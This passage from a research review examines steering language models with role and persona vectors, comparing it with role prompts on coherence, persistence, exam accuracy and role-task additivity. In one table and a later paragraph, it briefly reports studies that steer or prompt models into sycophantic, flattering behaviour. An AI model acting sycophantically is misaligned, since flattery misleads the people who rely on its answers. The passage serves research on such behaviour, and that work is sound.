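They also tested a simpler behaviour, answering in French, to find out whether the problem was specific to roles. They subtracted the average activation under the default prompt from the average under the instruction "Always answer in French", and added the resulting vector in the same way as a role vector. At a strength of 0.2, 76.7 per cent of Qwen's answers were in clean, coherent French, but at 0.3 only 23.3 per cent were, so even in Qwen the useful range was narrow. In Llama, the vector shifted the language towards French but made the text incoherent, and no strength produced any clean, coherent French answers.

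The French test shows that the injection code works in Qwen and that Llama's problem isn't specific to roles. The researchers changed the test's pass criterion after seeing Llama's garbled output, which would normally be a reason for caution. But Llama failed every version of the criterion, so the change affects only Qwen, which passed or failed the original version depending on whether answer length was measured in characters or tokens.

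The cause is unknown, but steering can work on Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues steered it with their persona vectors. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, used an ordinary difference in means at layer 15 and raised the model's average score for expressing an emotion from 16.5 to 58.6 out of 100.

One possible cause is the contrast used to build the vectors. The role vectors and the French vector both come from comparing an instructed model with a default one. Comparing opposing instructions, as is done for persona vectors, might cancel something that disrupts Llama's text. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suggest testing this, along with other layers, lower strengths and adding the vector to the prompt's tokens as well. The last change seems less promising, at least for traits, because Heyman and Vandeputte found little difference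 between steering only the answer and steering the question too.

### Does a vector's geometry predict whether it steers?

The Llama result might suggest that geometry says nothing about control. Other researchers have compared many behaviours to find out, with apparently conflicting results.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They used questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and computed each behaviour's vector as the average difference between the activations at the two answers. Steering worked on average, but it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions (3 to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour). *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*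 (2024) had already reported such reversals, which seem to arise partly because models prefer certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B".

Braun and colleagues found two properties that predicted better steering. One is directional agreement, which measures how closely the differences for individual questions point in the same direction as their average. The other is how well the vector separates activations with the behaviour from those without it, relative to the spread within each group:

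d′ = (mean with the behaviour − mean without it) / standard deviation

If the groups project to 3 and 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If they project to 12 and 2, with a standard deviation of 10, the gap is five times as large, but d′ is only 1 and the groups overlap heavily.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success. But they used the size of the gap without dividing it by the spread, so their measure would rank the two invented cases in the opposite order. Their paper also describes the measure inconsistently, in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in the trait scores of the example answers, which isn't a geometric property. The conflict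 with Braun and colleagues is therefore weaker than it appears.

The stability tests that Llama's role vectors passed compare averages over many answers, and an average can be stable even when the differences being averaged point in different directions. Suppose the differences for two questions are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and that other questions follow the same pattern. The average is (1, 0), and a researcher who used enough questions would get close to it every time, but each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. If the differences were (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the average would be the same, but each similarity would be 0.995.

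In Braun and colleagues' data, too, vectors extracted repeatedly with 200 to 500 training examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, although many of the behaviours were hard to steer. So the stability of Llama's role vectors was not a strong reason to expect them to work. Measuring agreement between individual questions would be a better test and might reveal a difference between Llama and Qwen that the published measures miss.

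A role vector that works may also be just one of several directions that would produce the role. Braun and colleagues extracted vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors steered about equally well, even though their pairwise cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

A more practical concern is that a vector can pick up the topic of its training examples. In an experiment with ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues took about 90 per cent of the training examples from one group of topics. The resulting vectors pointed mostly along the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and their steering score fell by 46 per cent. The researchers' own method keeps only the directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do. With the same skewed examples, its score fell by only 12 per cent. This supports comparing a role and the default on the same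 questions, because a vector that contains topic is harder to interpret and likely to steer worse.

Braun and colleagues' results and earlier work suggest that how well a behaviour can be steered depends more on the dataset than on the model. With role vectors, the model clearly matters too, since the same six roles worked in Qwen but mostly failed in Llama. Da Silva and colleagues found similar differences between models when they tested function vectors.

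### Is prompting generally better?

Whether adding a role vector makes the model play the role depends partly on the behaviour. Bas and Novak tested steering against a short prompt of the form "You are [persona description]" in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the target behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
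| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters and occupations, such as pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering changes a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That fits the result for Marie Curie, but the model must already have this knowledge, because it does well when prompted. For a pirate or a doctor, the cause could instead be a less precise contrast, because these characters have no clear opposite.

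Steering also made the answers less coherent. Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and steered answers often strayed from the question. As steering strength increased, coherence fell steadily, while the target behaviour became stronger at first and then weaker. If the averages include the strongest settings the researchers tried, they overstate the damage at a sensible strength.

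A fair comparison should therefore hold coherence constant. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for Chen and colleagues' three main traits. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared the two sets' trait scores.

| Trait score at the coherence of prompted answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 30.2 | 34.8 |
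| Trained vector, one layer, strength varies by token | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, constant strength | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 95.7 | 71.6 |

On this test, the ordinary persona vector scores far below the prompt in both models. When coherence was allowed to fall to 80, it scored 49.8 in Llama and 74.8 in Qwen, so much of its apparent strength depends on accepting less coherent text. Chen and colleagues also found that steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

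Heyman and Vandeputte think that part of the problem is adding the same vector at every token. When they measured how a prompt changes the activations, they found a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. Their method lets the strength depend on the activation x at each token:

x′ = x + a · max(0, w·x + b) · d

Here d is the steering direction, a is the overall strength, and w and b are learned. If w·x + b is 2 at one token and −0.3 at the next, the first token is steered with strength 2a and the second is not steered.

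The researchers trained these vectors on answers the model gave when prompted, and some of the vectors work better than the prompt. This may be partly because the researchers removed unsuccessful answers from the training data. So adding a vector can induce a trait at least as well as a prompt can, but averaging and subtracting activations doesn't find the best vector. The same might be true of roles, though the researchers in these studies didn't train such vectors for occupations.

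The comparison also depends on the quality of the prompt. Xenos and colleagues compared their refined vectors with a short instruction to focus on the target concept. The vectors did better on the five main personality traits in all three models tested, scoring, for example, 83.1 against 75.2 in Llama. But the instruction did better on open-ended concepts from the benchmark AxBench. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used much more detailed role prompts, so they compared steering with a stronger baseline.

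### Does the role last longer?

Steering might keep a model in a role longer than a system prompt does, because the vector acts on every new token, while the system prompt gets further from the newest text as the conversation grows. Earlier work found that models can drift from a system prompt's instructions within eight rounds. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested whether steering lasts longer, using 18 conversations of 30 turns for each condition, with Qwen at a temperature of 1.0 and Llama at zero.

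| Average role score, out of 3 | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Steered | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Steered, kept history | 2.39 | 2.27 | 2.18 | 1.91 |
| Prompt plus vector | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

An answer without any role usually scores 2, so even these small declines removed much of the difference between the prompted models and the default. In Qwen, scores fell under every condition. The rates of decline for steered and prompted answers weren't distinguishable. Answers given with both the prompt and the vector started highest, but their scores fell faster and ended at about the same level as with the prompt alone.

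Steering did beat prompting in Qwen's last five turns, with a success rate 13.3 percentage points higher. The researchers call this suggestive because they chose that window after seeing the first results. In the last ten turns, the prompted model also hit the length limit in 35.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 8.9 per cent for the steered model, and those answers counted as failures. Steering kept its lead when the researchers excluded them.

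Llama's success rate fell slightly more slowly with steering than with prompting, but it had less room to fall because it started at only 11.1 per cent on the first turn, compared with 44.4 per cent for prompting. With the prompt and vector combined, the success rate fell as quickly as with the prompt alone and was 11.1 percentage points higher over the last five turns, which the researchers also treat as suggestive.

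In this experiment, the model normally recomputes the attention keys and values for its earlier answers without the vector, which could explain why steering fades. The kept-history condition tests this by reusing the keys and values computed while the vector was active, so the effects of steering stay in the history. This made no distinguishable difference to the rate of decline in either model.

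Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite a study by Kang and colleagues (2026) in which the effect of steering the residual stream weakened over ten turns. Xenos and colleagues found that other steering methods also drifted over 20 turns, but that their own refined vectors kept a combined score of 80 per cent for the target concept and fluency and eventually matched a system prompt. How quickly steering fades may therefore depend on the vector, so a cleaner role vector might last longer than those tested so far.

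### Sounding like the role and acting like it

All these role scores come from judges who read the model's text. A game with a numerical choice can show whether steering changes the model's decisions as well as its writing. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used Chen and colleagues' method to extract vectors for altruism and forgiveness from Qwen2.5-7B, then had the model play simple economic games.

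They first used the altruism vector to monitor the model. Chen and colleagues had shown that projecting activations onto a persona vector can reveal a trait before it appears in the output. In the games, prompts that encouraged altruism led to higher projections and more generous answers. Prompts that encouraged selfishness gave about the same projections as no instruction. Either the model is selfish by default in these games, or the vector measures altruism but not selfishness.

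Steering with the altruism vector changed how the model played the Dictator Game, in which it has $100 and decides how much to give to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. It also talked more about kindness and less about utility when explaining its choices. Subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects. Subtracting a moderate amount made the model slightly more selfish, but subtracting larger amounts made it offer more money again.

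In a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model, stronger steering with the forgiveness vector made the judge rate the model's answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player and focus on the possible gains from sending money.

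Sun and Zhang used gpt-4.1-mini to rate the answers, the same model that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues use to score role answers. A judge that gives high scores to forgiving language could also give them to legal language. When Qwen is steered with a lawyer vector and gets the top score, its answer reads like a lawyer's, but the test doesn't separately measure whether the model would make a lawyer's decisions.

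## Does a role vector improve the model's answers in that role's field?

Prompting guides often recommend giving the model a role that fits the question, such as a doctor for a medical question. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, using nine open models, 162 roles (112 of them occupations) and 2,410 factual questions from MMLU. No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt that contained only the question, and some roles lowered it. Roles from the question's field scored only about 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from other fields.

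Accuracy rose a lot when the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers. But with 162 attempts, some role would often produce the right answer even if roles only changed answers at random. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, most methods did barely better than choosing a role at random, and in the Qwen model they did worse.

### Role vectors on exam questions

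Potertì and colleagues tested whether changing the activations directly would work better than a role prompt. They used 29 roles from the earlier study, 2,457 MMLU questions in eight fields, and seven models with one to nine billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen families. They took the model's choice to be whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" had the highest score as the next token, so the model didn't write out an answer.

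The study computed each role vector by comparing requests that a person in the role might make with general requests, so the vector may represent a topic more than a role. For each role, the study used 70 per cent of the field's questions to choose the best layer and token position, and kept the other 30 per cent for the final test. It then added the chosen vector while the model answered questions in all eight fields, and ablated the vector in a separate run.

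They report Gemma 2 9B in most detail because its results correlated best with those of the other models. Adding the vector raised accuracy in the role's own field for 27 of the 29 roles, and ablating it lowered accuracy there for all 29. The vectors for five medical roles also raised Gemma's accuracy on MedQA, a separate set of medical exam questions, from 52 per cent without a vector to 53.6 with the nurse vector, 54.0 with the dentist, 54.1 with the physician, 54.4 with the surgeon and 55.0 with the doctor.

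These results are weak evidence of expertise, because vectors for roles outside a field sometimes raised accuracy more than vectors for roles within it. The physicist vector raised Gemma's accuracy in medicine by 5.9 per cent, more than any medical role's vector did. The nurse vector raised accuracy in maths by 16.7 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the mathematician vector.

### From percentages to questions

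The percentages are relative to the model's score without a vector. Gemma got 29 per cent of the maths questions right without one, so a relative gain of 16.7 per cent is less than five percentage points.

The maths and law results don't match the test sizes listed in the table. The table lists 87 maths questions, so a score of 29 per cent would mean 25 right answers, and one more would be a relative gain of 4 per cent. But the maths column contains gains of 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 per cent. Those are the steps to expect if the model started with 84 right answers, which is 29 per cent of the full set of 287 maths questions. The law score of 0.69 isn't possible on the 60 questions listed, since 41 right answers would give 0.68 and 42 would give 0.70. The appendix tables for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-7B show the same pattern.

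The published figures therefore appear to cover all 2,457 questions, including those the researchers used to choose the vectors. In an earlier version of the paper, *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025), they had no separate validation set and chose each vector using the same questions on which they reported results. Both versions also give the same counts of directions that improved accuracy, though a smaller test set should have changed those counts.

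The tables suggest this but don't establish how the researchers ran the final test. If this is right, the gains in each role's own field are overstated, because most of those questions were also used to choose the best vector from many candidates. The gains in other fields aren't inflated in this way, and neither are the MedQA results, since its questions weren't used in the choice.

Converted into questions, with the full sets as the basis, Gemma's results are as follows:

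| Field | Questions | Right without a vector (approx.) | Best gain, role from the field | Best gain, role from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 492 | 331 | economic researcher, +19 | nurse, +18 |
| Electrical engineering and computing | 247 | 162 | software engineer, +2 | economist and economic researcher, +1 |
| Law | 200 | 139 | bailiff, +3 | seven roles, +3 |
| Maths | 287 | 84 | mathematician, +8 | nurse, +14 |
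| Medicine | 241 | 169 | surgeon, +8 | physicist and electrical engineer, +10 |
| Natural science | 590 | 313 | biologist, +35 | economic researcher, +28 |
| Politics | 200 | 185 | enthusiast and partisan, +2 | many roles, +2 |
| Psychology | 200 | 159 | psychologist, +5 | economic researcher and surgeon, +4 |

The most helpful role vector comes from the field itself in four of the eight fields. In two others, a role from the field ties for first, and in the remaining two, a role from outside the field does best. That is better than chance, but the way the researchers chose the vectors would produce some advantage by itself. The six natural-science vectors improved scores by an average of 7.3 questions in both maths and medicine, compared with 6.3 for the maths roles in maths and 5.8 for the medical roles in medicine.

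Many of these differences are too small to interpret, and the tables give no margins of error. Suppose a vector turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. The net gain is ten questions, but its standard error is about √30, or 5.5, so the gain could be luck. The nurse vector's lead of six questions over the mathematician vector isn't evidence that the nurse vector contains more maths, but it also doesn't support the idea that the mathematician vector contains mathematical expertise.

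The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more mixed. All six natural-science vectors raised its accuracy in natural science, by about 7 to 13 questions out of 590, while only three of the other 23 vectors raised it at all. This is the paper's best evidence that role vectors help specifically in their own field, though gains this small could also come from choosing the vectors on some of the same questions used to test them. The mathematician vector, however, added about 12 right answers in medicine and four in maths.

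### Removing a role vector

Ablation should be a stronger test. If Gemma relies on the mathematician direction for maths, removing that direction should lower its accuracy in maths but have little effect in law. Ablation reduced Gemma's right answers in maths from 84 to 63, a relative fall of 25 per cent, but accuracy also fell by 20 per cent in law and 19 per cent in natural science. The maths score was worse than random guessing, which would get about 72 right.

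Some ablations did far more damage. Removing the dentist direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut its accuracy in medicine from 71 to about 21 per cent and left it between 18 and 29 per cent in every field, roughly the level of guessing. In Qwen-7B, removing any one of eight role directions more than halved accuracy in economics, although none of those roles is related to economics. The models evidently lost something more basic than knowledge of dentistry or ecology. Ablation sets the activations' projection onto the role direction to zero, so it also removes anything that all exam questions share along that direction.

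The rule for choosing vectors doesn't screen out such cases. It requires that ablating a direction not improve accuracy, and a direction whose ablation breaks the model easily meets that requirement.

Ablation can also improve accuracy. Removing the politician direction from Gemma raised its maths score from 84 right answers to 123, which is about the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same questions. Removing the sheriff, partisan or psychologist direction raised Gemma's score by 29 to 33 answers. These four directions may overlap heavily, since removing any of them also raised natural science scores and slightly lowered politics and psychology scores.

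Potertì and colleagues suggest that ablation sometimes removes noise, and that other useful directions make up for the loss. Another possibility is that Gemma had trouble choosing an answer letter, for example because it favoured one. Its ordinary maths score was only 12 questions above guessing, so such a problem could have hidden some of its ability. Counting how often it chose each letter before and after ablation would test this, but the paper doesn't report those counts.

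### Do the helpful directions represent the roles?

Potertì and colleagues studied what the role vectors represent using patch-scoping, which interprets a vector through the model's own writing. They asked each model "What does ♦ represent?" and added the vector at three times its normal size. The symbol has no fixed meaning, so the vector should strongly influence the answer. Without a vector, Llama 3.1 8B described a Unicode character used in mathematics. With a chemist vector, it described a radical or small molecule in a chemical reaction.

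Claude 3.5 Haiku then compared each steered answer with the unsteered one and judged whether the vector was steering the model towards the role. The researchers ran this check on every direction that had improved accuracy in the role's field, not only the one they chose for each role. In Gemma 2 9B, Claude judged that 371 of 1,217 such directions, or 30 per cent, steered the model towards the role. In the other six models, the share ranged from 6 per cent in Qwen-1.8B to 17 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

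So most of the directions that help have no recognisable connection to the role. The judge's instructions were also fairly generous, because they asked for content related to the role's domain. The answer about molecules counts as a chemist's because it discusses chemistry, even though nothing in it suggests that a chemist is speaking. But a role may be present even when the judge doesn't recognise it, because patch-scoping often captures a concept without producing its name, and a vector at three times its normal size may garble the answer. The paper doesn't report how often the judge would identify a chemist in answers steered with a lawyer vector or a random one, so the percentages have no baseline.

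The 1,217 helpful directions average about 42 per role in a single model. If directions that raise the score are that easy to find, finding one for a chemist is only weak evidence that the direction is related to chemistry.

### A general push, and the missing control

Potertì and colleagues interpret their results differently in the two versions of their paper. In the earlier version, which focused on Qwen-7B, they reported gains in the relevant fields and marginal effects elsewhere. In the published version, they emphasise the unexpected gains in other fields and suggest that a role vector may introduce "structured, expert-like signals" that help the model stay on task or generalise better, whatever the subject. They acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the mechanism, that the directions might represent other concepts, and that steering might reduce accuracy on unrelated tasks or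 make the model overconfident.

A general push of this kind fits the Gemma results better than 29 separate kinds of expertise would. But the experiments don't show that the push has anything to do with experts, because the paper reports no test with random directions. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues included such a test in their study of how role vectors affect open answers. A single random vector would be too weak a comparison here, because each role vector was picked from dozens of candidates. The control should be the best of equally many random vectors, chosen by the same rule.

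The medical vectors still helped on new questions from MedQA, with gains of 1.6 to 3 percentage points. But Potertì and colleagues tested only medical roles on MedQA, and on the MMLU medical questions the physicist and electrical engineer vectors had done better than all five medical vectors. Without results for those two on MedQA, the gain there isn't evidence of medical specialisation either.

The claim that role vectors work better than role prompts also needs a fairer test. Potertì and colleagues compare their results with those of Zheng and colleagues, who used mostly different models and didn't tune a prompt for each field. A direct comparison would test both methods on the same models, with as many prompts to choose from as vectors.

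### Steering on reasoning problems

Anyi Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on the same models. They built vectors for two roles, a mathematics teacher and a quiz contestant, from sparse-autoencoder features that became more active when a prompt assigned the role. They added the vector to the activation at the question's last token, then rescaled the sum to the activation's original length. They tested the models on GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems), SVAMP (1,000 simple arithmetic problems, many with distracting details) and CSQA (1,221 common-sense questions with five options). The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and included zero, one or four worked examples.

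Steering improved accuracy in 25 of the 27 comparisons across three models and left it unchanged in the other two. The role prompt improved accuracy in only 12, even though the researchers used the best of five versions each time. Steering beat the best role prompt in 17. The role prompt results broadly agree with what Zheng and colleagues had found.

The count of 25 includes some very small gains. With four worked examples, steering raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on SVAMP from 81.2 to 81.3 per cent, a difference of one problem, and on GSM8K from 66.57 to 66.79 per cent, a difference of three. The researchers set the steering strength, which ranged from 3 to 35, separately for each model, test and number of examples, and they do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose it. The choice of strength alone could produce gains this small.

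The larger effects appear without worked examples:

| Accuracy without worked examples | No role | Role prompt, average of five | Role prompt, best of five | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 35.9% | 38.1% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 59.8% | 50.8% | 54.6% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CSQA | 31.9% | 20.3% | 27.3% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 18.4% | 21.5% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
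| Gemma 2 2B, SVAMP | 31.6% | 50.6% | 55.1% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CSQA | 17.2% | 22.3% | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GSM8K | 39.1% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SVAMP | 37.5% | 69.3% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CSQA | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 48.1% |

Whether role prompts or role vectors work better depends mostly on the model. In Llama, the role prompts lowered accuracy on all three tests, while the vectors raised it. In the two Gemma models, the role prompts raised accuracy on all three tests, and on SVAMP they helped far more than steering did. These results make it hard to argue that the vector isolates whatever makes a role prompt useful, because the vector helps in Llama, where the prompt does harm, and provides only a fraction of the prompt's benefit in Gemma.

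As a control, Anyi Wang and colleagues replaced the 15 highest-ranked features with lower-ranked ones, and the gains mostly shrank. On CSQA, Llama's gain of 7.9 points became a loss of 1.2 when they used the features ranked 6 to 20. So the choice of features matters, but they kept the other settings fixed, and the lower-ranked features may also have shifted the activations less. They also didn't test the quiz contestant's vector on maths or the teacher's on common sense.

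In one SVAMP problem, a buyer has 93 dollars to spend on packs of DVDs that cost 107 dollars each, with a discount of 106 dollars per pack. Without steering, the model divided 93 by 107. With steering, it began with "Math is a process", subtracted the discount to get a price of one dollar, and answered 93. Several other steered answers open with the same sentence. The highest-ranked teacher feature directly makes words such as "math" more probable, and opening with such a sentence may lead the model to write out its steps more carefully.

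### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge?

Neither method has an obvious way to add facts the model lacks. Potertì and colleagues built their vectors from requests without answers, and added the same vector to every question. Such a vector could make stored medical knowledge easier to reach, or it could help with something unrelated to medicine, such as choosing an answer letter. The politician result in Gemma fits the second possibility, because removing a direction from the activations can't add knowledge of maths.

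The models could do much better on the reasoning tests than they did without examples. Llama scored 31.9 per cent on CSQA with no examples and 72.2 per cent with four, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed. Steering closed about a fifth of that gap. On SVAMP, Gemma 2 9B rose from 37.5 to 81.2 per cent with four examples, and the best role prompt closed most of that gap without any examples.

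Part of the difference may come from unfinished answers. The researchers limited every answer to 150 tokens, which is short for step-by-step reasoning. Gemma 2 2B scored 17.2 per cent on CSQA without examples, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options, which suggests many of its answers never reached a clear choice. Worked examples show the model how to be brief. A vector or role prompt that made answers shorter would also raise the score without improving the reasoning. Repeating the test with a longer limit would show how much of the gain remains.

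Researchers could separate the explanations by examining the questions a model gets right only with the vector. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 medical questions correctly, and a doctor vector raises this to 68 by correcting eight answers and spoiling none. The researchers could put those eight questions to the unsteered model again, with worked examples, different wordings and the options in another order. If it then answers all eight correctly, the vector has only made existing knowledge easier to use. In their tests of function vectors, Todd and colleagues similarly included only queries that the model could answer when given examples.

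That check wouldn't show whether the improvement depends on the role. To test that, the researchers would need to ask the model the same 100 questions with a physicist vector and with the best of many random vectors. If those vectors correct mostly the same eight answers, the doctor vector has no special connection to medicine. If only medical vectors correct them, and still do when the model has to write the answer instead of picking a letter, the evidence for field-specific expertise would be much stronger.

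## How do role and task combine within a forward pass?

A prompt that assigns a role usually also sets a task, as in "As a lawyer, review this contract", and the model has to use both from the first token of its answer. If their effects simply added up in the residual stream, a researcher could measure each separately and predict the model's state for any combination. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested how far this additivity holds in three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen2.5 3B).

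### The effect of a role plus the effect of a task

For each combination, Xu ran the model on four prompts, with either the role or a baseline role and either the task or a baseline task. The baseline role is "a thoughtful person", and the baseline task is to give advice to someone facing a difficult decision. If h is the residual stream at a given layer and token, the two effects are

persona effect = h(role, baseline task) − h(baseline role, baseline task)

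task effect = h(baseline role, task) − h(baseline role, baseline task)

The interaction is the part of the combined change that these two effects leave unexplained:

interaction = h(role, task) − h(baseline role, baseline task) − persona effect − task effect

Take an invented state with two coordinates, for a lawyer who writes a haiku:

- thoughtful person, advice: (1, 1)
- lawyer, advice: (4, 1)
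- thoughtful person, haiku: (1, 5)
- lawyer, haiku: (4, 4)

The persona effect is (3, 0) and the task effect is (0, 4). Adding both to the baseline gives (1, 1) + (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (4, 5). The real state is (4, 4), so the interaction is (0, −1).

The persona effect is a kind of role vector, but it is computed from a single pair of prompts, one with the role and one with another character instead of the default assistant. Much of what all roles share should therefore cancel out.

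To test whether the interaction matters, Xu gives the model the full prompt and replaces its real state at one layer and one token with the predicted sum. In the example, (4, 5) would replace (4, 4). The later layers continue from the new state. Xu compares the model's predictions with and without the replacement over the first ten tokens of its normal answer. Both runs process the same ten tokens, so an early difference in word choice can't affect the rest of the comparison.

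The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities, p and q:

KL = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) / q(token)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. If the replacement changes them to 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37.

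### Where the sum works

Xu used two sets of prompts. The smaller set has 12 combinations of four characters (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks: commenting on universal basic income, writing a haiku about Monday mornings and recommending a book. The larger set has 48 combinations of six tasks with eight occupations, including engineer, doctor, lawyer and chef, each described at some length. Xu didn't run the larger set on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen.

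| Median KL divergence | Combinations | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 12 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 12 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 12 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 48 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 48 | 0.229 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
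| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 48 | 0.518 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 7 | 12 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 15 | 12 | 0.065 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 7 | 48 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, layer 20 | 48 | 0.198 | 0.231 | 0.279 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 9 | 12 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 20 | 12 | 0.074 | 0.104 | 0.040 |

In the early and middle layers, replacing the real state with the sum hardly changes the model's predictions. The match gets worse in later layers, most of all at Gemma's last prompt token, where the divergence reaches 1.371 at layer 18 on the smaller set. Xu concludes that role and task combine additively in a small region, namely the last prompt token and the first two generated tokens in early to middle layers.

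The directions support this, since the cosine similarity at Gemma's layer 14 between the actual combined change and the sum of the two effects was 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the token and the set of prompts. Four unrelated states of equal length would give about 0.58, because both sides of the comparison subtract the same baseline state. The persona and task effects had a similarity of only about 0.2 to each other, so they point in largely different directions.

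The replacement test is weaker evidence because the role text is still in the prompt, and later layers can attend to it whatever the replaced state contains. A low divergence could therefore mean that the sum carries the role correctly, or that the state at this one token matters little for the role. Replacing the real state with one that leaves out the persona effect would distinguish these explanations, but Xu does not report the divergence for such a test.

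A related test on 24 of the longer prompts favours the second explanation. For each occupation, Xu listed words that suggest it, such as "redundancy" for the engineer and "symptoms" for the doctor, and checked whether any appeared in the first 80 tokens of the answer. With the full prompt, 16 of the 24 answers contained such a word. When Xu replaced the real state at layer 14 of the last prompt token with the sum, 14 did. When Xu instead subtracted the persona effect from the real state at the same place, 15 did. The count fell sharply only when Xu removed the role text from the prompt, to 1 of 24.

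The interaction can also be fairly large without changing the predictions much. Xu suggests this is because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. A sum of (8, 10) and a real state of (4, 5) would then give the next layer the same input. Xu didn't test this explanation.

### Why one vector cannot replace the role prompt

An attention head uses the keys and values of earlier tokens to attend to them. The software stores these in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. If the prompt begins "You are a lawyer", the cache holds keys and values for "lawyer" at every layer, so attention heads can still take in information directly from that word when the model writes the fiftieth token of its answer.

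Xu measured how much of the role depends on this access to the prompt. He removed the role description, so that the prompt began "As a thoughtful person", and then inserted a state from the full role prompt at the last token. Without any insertion, the median divergence from the answer with the full role prompt was 3.05. Inserting the sum at layer 14 reduced it to 2.84. Inserting the real state from the role prompt reduced it to 2.64, which closed only about 13 per cent of the gap, so errors in the sum can't be the main problem. Inserting the sum at several layers didn't help either, with a divergence of 2.81 for three layers and 3.01 for nine.

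Hendel and colleagues, by contrast, kept most of a model's accuracy by replacing the state at one token. Their tasks had one-token answers, whereas Xu's comparison covers ten tokens. A state inserted at the last prompt token directly determines only the first token of the answer. It can affect later tokens only through attention, as one of many positions they can attend to. Another possible explanation is that the last token's state lacks most of the information in the role description. Reporting the divergence for the first generated token alone would show which explanation matters more.

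Other work also suggests that the role's own tokens remain important. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) reports that the model turns the tokens of a persona description into richer representations, which middle attention layers then use to shape the output. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) describes a head at layer 22 that gives about 22 percentage points more of its attention to the persona description when the prompt assigns a sycophantic persona. The increase is nearly the same for three kinds of sycophancy, so the head seems to respond to the presence of such a persona rather than its details.

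Attention patterns can be misleading, however. The head whose attention changed most in that study, at layer 26, had no causal effect on the model's behaviour. Its attention shifted because the residual stream already contained information about the persona. Xu also infers what attention does indirectly, from the failed replacements, and didn't run the direct test of blocking attention to the role text.

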